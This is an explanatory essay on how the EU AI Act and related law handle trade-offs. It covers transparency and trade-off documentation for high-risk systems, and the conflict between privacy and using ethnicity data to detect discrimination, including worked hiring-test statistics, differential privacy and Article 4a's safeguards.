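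Companies cannot simply invoke trade secrets to refuse an explanation. If Dun & Bradstreet believes that an explanation would reveal one, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much CK may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access in such cases. The Austrian court still has to decide CK's dispute, but the interpretation binds other national courts that face the same issue, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

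The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output, so it protects more people, though the explanation they receive may be less detailed.

### How the Act handles conflicts among its requirements

Article 9 obliges providers to manage risks throughout a system's life. Under paragraph 4, they must consider how the requirements interact, so that their measures reduce risk more effectively and strike "an appropriate balance" in how they meet the requirements. They cannot drop a requirement to achieve that balance, because Article 8 makes all of them mandatory. A provider could not use high accuracy to defend a system that deployers are unable to interpret. Above the minimum, however, providers have a lot of discretion, since the minimum itself is defined by words like "sufficiently" and "appropriate".

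Paragraph 5 requires measures that leave a remaining risk that "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and overall. It does not specify who judges this, so in practice the provider judges first. The provider must also reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible". The Commission's original proposal had "as far as possible", and the European Parliament wanted more room for reasonableness and for weighing costs against benefits. The final text does not explain what to do when a feasible change reduces one risk and increases another. For example, a readable model may make errors easier to contest but produce more of them. Providers must define their metrics and probability thresholds before testing, which at least makes it harder to change them afterwards.

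Under point 2(b) of Annex IV, the technical file must include decisions about any possible trade-off "regarding the technical solutions adopted to comply" with the high-risk requirements. This covers a choice of accuracy over transparency, so it is the Act's nearest equivalent to the Guidelines' duty to document trade-offs. The same point requires the rationale for "key design choices", but for trade-offs it mentions only the decisions. A provider might therefore record that it chose a neural network without recording how well a readable model performed. Under Recital 65, which is not binding, providers should explain their choice of risk measures and, when relevant, involve experts and external stakeholders.

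Few people will be able to read the file:

| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Market surveillance authorities | The full documentation and the training and test data, where their tasks require it; the source code only if other checks do not suffice |
| Public bodies that protect fundamental rights | The documentation they need for their mandate, through the market surveillance authority |
| Deployers | The instructions for use |
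| People affected and the general public | No right to the file |

Providers must keep the file for ten years, and the authorities that receive it must protect trade secrets. If a police force develops its own system, the file stays on its premises, and only authority staff with security clearance may read it. For most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit scoring, providers assess their own compliance under Article 43, without review by an outside body. The record of a trade-off may go unread outside the company unless an authority asks for the file, perhaps after a complaint.

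### Who decides what is acceptable

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Oxford researchers Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt object to the idea behind this arrangement, arguing that the EU has conflated trustworthiness with the acceptability of risks. A provider or regulator may find a system's risks acceptable while the people subject to it have good reasons not to trust it, for instance because they distrust the authority that uses it. The EU also cannot count on citizens to trust a system just because experts have approved its risks.

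Their related paper, *Three Pathways for Standardisation* (2024), concerns technical standards. Under Article 40, a system that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The committees that write standards therefore have a large influence over what "appropriate" accuracy or "sufficient" transparency means. Laux and colleagues argue that if the committees answer such questions themselves, technical experts will make political choices with little public participation, but if they only record existing agreement, they leave the difficult choices to developers and users.

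There is still a reasonable case for this arrangement. The Act covers exam marking, border control and credit scoring, and no single error rate would suit them all. Providers know their systems best, and committees can revise a standard more quickly than Parliament can amend a law. The legislature also kept some control. Article 41 lets the Commission adopt its own specifications if standards are late or do not adequately address fundamental rights. Article 82 lets an authority demand changes to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's rights. An authority can therefore overrule the provider's judgement of acceptable risk, but it has to notice the problem first, and the Act gives it no clearer measure of acceptable risk than it gives the provider.

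The standards are late. The Commission requested them in 2023 from CEN and CENELEC, the European standards organisations, which missed the original deadline of April 2025. A first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment in October 2025. The next month, the Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start once standards and other support were available, and by December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. The law of July 2026 sets fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready. It also directs the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the Act and EU product law together.

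Laux and colleagues propose that standards should require "ethical disclosure by default", meaning minimum tests, documentation and public reports, so that people with legitimate authority over a particular use can make the value choices. Ferrario similarly recommends standardised reports that allow auditors to compare systems. For a credit model, such a report could include the accuracy of the best readable alternative, how often the added explanations failed faithfulness tests, and how many wrong decisions people got corrected. A regulator or consumer group could then use this evidence to dispute the trade-off, which is hard when the only record of it is in a confidential file.

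## Using sensitive data to detect discrimination: privacy against fairness

The AI HLEG's 2018 draft mentioned a conflict between privacy and the detection of discrimination, but the final Guidelines do not. The pilot list still creates this conflict by asking practitioners both whether they could develop a system with little or no sensitive data and whether they had tested it for bias on specific populations. Many organisations cannot do both, because they can compare groups only if someone knows who belongs to each.

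### How much data a bias test needs

Suppose a company uses software to choose which applicants to interview (the numbers here are invented). The tool passes 450 of 900 applicants from the ethnic majority, or 50%, and 30 of 100 applicants from a minority, or 30%. The overall pass rate of 48% does not show this gap of 20 percentage points. Removing ethnicity from the tool's inputs would not necessarily close the gap, because other inputs, such as an applicant's address or school, may correlate with ethnicity.

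To find the gap, the company could ask all 1,000 applicants for their ethnicity. If it asked a random 200 instead, it would get about 20 minority records. The uncertainty of the result depends on the pass rate p and the number of records n:

95% interval ≈ p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Over many repeated samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. If both samples showed pass rates of 50% and 30%, the company would get these results:

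| Applicants who disclose their ethnicity | Minority records | Interval for the minority pass rate | Interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 10% to 50% | −1 to 41 points |
| 1,000 | 100 | 21% to 39% | 10 to 30 points |

With 200 disclosures, the company could not rule out chance as the cause of the gap. Collecting less data protects privacy but weakens the test, especially for the smallest groups. Even the larger test would not prove discrimination, because qualifications might explain the gap. To check this, the company would have to compare similar applicants in smaller groups, which requires still more data.

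### Why principles do not settle the conflict

In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*, Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) criticised the many sets of AI principles then circulating. Most people can agree on such principles because the wording commits them to very little. They may also mean different things by the same word. In the hiring example, one person might call the tool fair only if both groups pass at the same rate, while another might accept any gap explained by differences in qualifications. The principles also conflict once people apply them to a real case.

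Brent Mittelstadt made a related objection in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), summarised in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024). Principles have worked reasonably well in medicine because doctors share goals, have a long professional history with clear duties, have methods for applying principles in practice, and answer to their profession for mistakes. AI developers mostly lack these things, so the same principles guide them less.

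Whittlestone and her colleagues at Cambridge wanted the field to study the tensions themselves, which they call "apparent, contingent or fundamental". A fundamental tension is a strict trade-off, in which getting more of one value means losing some of another. People then have to choose, which the team thinks takes extensive public engagement as well as weighing costs and benefits. A contingent tension comes from the current limits of technology or society, so research might remove it. An apparent tension is presumably one that disappears on closer inspection.

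The label affects what an organisation should do. If a tension is contingent, it may be better to delay a system until researchers find a better method. But Whittlestone and colleagues point out that delay also postpones the benefits, and that anyone who uses the technology now still has to make the trade-off.

The same team identified four central tensions in a longer research roadmap, *Ethical and societal implications of algorithms, data, and artificial intelligence* (2019). According to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI ethics must move beyond lists of ‘principles’*, one is between privacy and better services, and another between accurate predictions and equal treatment. Neither is quite the conflict in the hiring example, where the company needs the sensitive data to check for unfairness.

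### Whether other methods could remove the conflict

If the company could test its tool without learning anyone's ethnicity, the tension would be contingent or only apparent. It might try to do so in at least three ways.

An organisation testing a hiring tool for ethnic discrimination could use synthetic data, meaning artificial records. For instance, it could write pairs of CVs that differ only in a name that suggests the applicant's ethnicity, and check whether the tool treats them differently. This is similar to the experiment by Karvonen and Marks on language models, and it needs no data about real applicants. But it would not detect a gap in outcomes between ethnic groups that comes from real differences in applicants' records, such as where they went to school. To build artificial records that reproduce those differences, someone would first need real data that includes ethnicity.

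The company could also rely on volunteers. This respects people's choices if applicants feel free to refuse a possible employer. However, volunteers may differ from other applicants. If 20 of the 100 minority applicants volunteered and nine of them passed, their pass rate would be 45%. Even if only 26% of the other 80 passed, the company would see a gap of five points instead of 20.

A trusted third party, such as a statistics office, looks more promising. It could collect ethnicity directly from applicants, receive the tool's decisions from the employer and return only the pass rate for each group. The employer would not receive any individual's ethnicity, though it might guess some from the results for very small groups. Applicants would still have to disclose their ethnicity to the third party.

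Better methods can partly resolve the conflict between privacy and fairness by reducing how many people disclose their ethnicity and how many others see it. But a test of real outcomes still requires someone to know or estimate who belongs to each group. Estimating ethnicity from names would not avoid the problem, because the estimates would also be sensitive and some would be wrong.

### When a privacy technique increases bias

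Privacy and fairness can also conflict when a company trains its model. Differential privacy is the main formal standard for limiting what a model can reveal about the people in its training data. A training method M meets the standard if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and for any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are close to zero, adding or removing one person's record hardly changes the result, so an outsider can learn little about that person from the model.

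*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) describes how the usual method of training a model privately can make it less accurate for minorities. In ordinary training, each record adjusts the model to predict that record better, and a worse prediction produces a larger adjustment. The private method caps the size of each record's adjustment, averages the adjustments and adds random noise. If a model predicts poorly for a small group, that group's records produce the largest adjustments, so the cap reduces their influence the most.

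Suppose 900 majority records each pull with a strength of 0.8 and 100 minority records each pull with a strength of 4 (these numbers are also invented). If we ignore direction, the minority accounts for 400 of 1,120 units, or 36%. Capping each record's pull at 1 reduces the minority's share to 100 of 820 units, or 12%.

*Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Douglas and Lu, 2023) reviews literature suggesting that differential privacy usually reduces overall accuracy only slightly, but can reduce it much more for under-represented groups. Specially designed models can partly offset this loss. A company that measured only overall accuracy might not notice the larger loss for these groups, and it would need data on group membership to detect it.

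Fairness techniques can also reduce privacy. Cresswell reports that training a model to give more weight to a small group can make it memorise records from that group, which makes it easier for attackers to work out who was in the training data. Members of a minority may therefore be harmed whether the developer favours privacy or fairness. Cresswell deliberately looks for harmful interactions, so the paper shows that these effects occur but not how often they outweigh the benefits.

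### Five ways of making the trade-off

Sanderson and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, compared five approaches to trade-offs in their 2024 paper. Here is how each might work in the hiring example:

| Approach | What the company might do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Let one value dominate | Put privacy first and record no ethnicity | Leaves no room for balance |
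| Reduce the worst risk, then add safeguards | Record ethnicity to reduce the risk of discrimination, then secure the data | The company may misjudge the risk, and the safeguards may not be enough |
| Compare designs in advance | Set out how asking nobody, 200 people or everyone affects each value | Gets complicated with many designs |
| Score and rank the options | Give each value a weight and choose the highest total | The scores and weights are subjective |
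| Balance principles under set conditions | Record ethnicity only if this meets six conditions | Developers can still reach different results |

The weights can decide the ranking. Suppose that asking everyone scores 9 out of 10 for fairness and 3 for privacy, while asking 200 people scores 4 and 7. With equal weights, asking everyone ranks first, by 6.0 to 5.5. If privacy gets 60% of the weight, asking 200 people ranks first, by 5.8 to 5.4. The calculation explains how the company reached its decision but doesn't justify the weights.

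The six conditions come from medical ethics and are more useful here. Developers must have a stronger justification for the value they favour, a realistic chance of achieving their aim and no morally preferable alternative. They must infringe the other value as little as the aim allows, minimise the negative effects and treat everyone affected impartially.

Asking only 200 people would probably fail the condition of a realistic chance, since the test could not reliably distinguish a 20-point gap from random variation. Although this option seems to infringe privacy less, those 200 people would give up some privacy for very little benefit. Asking everyone is easier to defend, provided that the company intends to act on what it finds and no less intrusive test would work.

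Sanderson and colleagues do not think any one approach suits every organisation. They propose a three-step framework: identify tensions at the start of the design, prioritise or weigh the values using one or more of the approaches, then justify and document the decision. This is close to the procedure in the Guidelines. The main improvement is that the six conditions give developers specific points to address in the record, though applying them still requires judgement.

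### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

EU data protection law generally prohibits the use of special category data, which includes ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, with narrow exceptions. Sex is not a special category, so a company can compare men and women under the ordinary rules. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for and correct biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause unlawful discrimination. In 2024, the Act added an exception in Article 10(5) that let providers use special category data for this purpose when strictly necessary.

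In hiring, the provider is often a software company and the deployer is the employer. Article 10(5) did not cover the employer, which deals with the applicants and may cause bias through how it uses the tool. The article also did not cover systems outside the high-risk category.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced Article 10(5) with Article 4a. Providers of high-risk systems may still use special category data to detect and correct bias. Deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, may now also use such data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct the same kinds of bias. The legislature gave the example of tools that assess applications for public permits or licences, where bias could keep some groups from public services.

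Article 4a specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, so a police force might now be able to use ethnicity data to check for bias in its forecasts of where crime will occur.

The wider permission does not create a duty to test. Providers of high-risk systems will have that duty from December 2027, and they can already use Article 4a to prepare.

### The six safeguards

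Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet all of these conditions, as well as the ordinary rules of data protection law:

- **No adequate substitute.** Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively. If pairs of artificial CVs would reveal the bias, the company may not collect real applicants' ethnicity.
- **Limits on re-use.** The organisation must use technical means to restrict further use of the data, along with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures. These include pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
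- **Controlled access.** Only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality may see the data, and the organisation must document access.
- **No sharing.** Other parties may not receive the data or have access to it. An employer could not send applicants' ethnicity to its software supplier, but it could presumably run the test itself and report the pass rates.
- **Deletion.** The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. It may therefore have to collect new data to test a later version of the tool.
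- **Recorded reasons.** Its records must explain why using the data was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

The ban on sharing makes it harder to use a trusted third party. A company that had already collected the data could not pass them to an outside auditor, and it is unclear whether a contractor working on its instructions counts as another party. A statistics office could collect the data itself, but it would need its own legal basis unless it was also a provider or deployer.

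### The dispute over strict necessity

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed on 19 November 2025, would have lowered the threshold for using special category data to detect discrimination. Providers of high-risk systems could have used such data when "necessary", and everyone else when "necessary and proportionate". The Commission argued that systems outside the high-risk category can also discriminate, and that a wider permission would make it easier to comply with data protection law. It described its amendments to the AI Act as technical and carried out no new impact assessment, although a staff paper examined the reasons for the amendments and their costs.

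*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* is the January 2026 reply from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. The two bodies supported the wider permission in principle but wanted everyone to use sensitive data only where strictly necessary. For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted to limit the permission to cases where the possible harm from bias was serious enough to justify using the data. They also asked for examples, and for clarity on whether the new rule was a permission or a duty.

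The final law requires strict necessity throughout, gives an example and states that the extension creates no duty. It lists the relevant kinds of harm but does not separately require the harm to be serious.

The change of wording may matter less than one would expect from the dispute, because the Commission's draft already contained all six safeguards, including the condition that other data would not be enough. Still, the word "strictly" makes it harder to collect data just because they would be useful. In the hiring example, the company would probably have to explain why it needed to ask 1,000 people instead of 200, and the interval calculation would help it do so.

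### Whether the wider permission is justified

The main argument for the wider permission is that discrimination also occurs outside the uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk. The EDPB and EDPS accept that no such list can be complete. They also note that using special category data creates risks for the people in the dataset, but that undetected bias may harm everyone the system later assesses. In the hiring example, equal pass rates would give 20 more minority applicants an interview in each round of 1,000.

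Many more organisations may now hold sensitive data that could do serious harm if someone stole or misused it. Small companies may be bad at protecting it. Article 4a does not require an authority to approve the test in advance, so the organisation itself first decides whether using the data is strictly necessary. Data protection authorities can check this later, but only if they know which organisations to check.

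On balance, the extension seems reasonable, because the old rule gave employers and many other users no dedicated legal route to test for some of the most serious kinds of discrimination. The bigger weakness is that these users still don't have to test. A company that suspects a problem may prefer not to, since proof of a gap between groups could help a rejected applicant sue.

Article 4a leaves less for the organisation to decide than the procedure in the Guidelines does. The legislature decided that bias detection can justify some loss of privacy, and it set binding conditions. The duty to record reasons is also stricter than the documentation duty in Annex IV, which mentions decisions about trade-offs but not the reasons for them.

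But this duty applies only to organisations that use the data. An employer that decides not to test has also made a trade-off, which it would have to acknowledge and justify under the Guidelines. Under Article 4a, however, it can leave the 30% pass rate undiscovered without recording why it didn't test.
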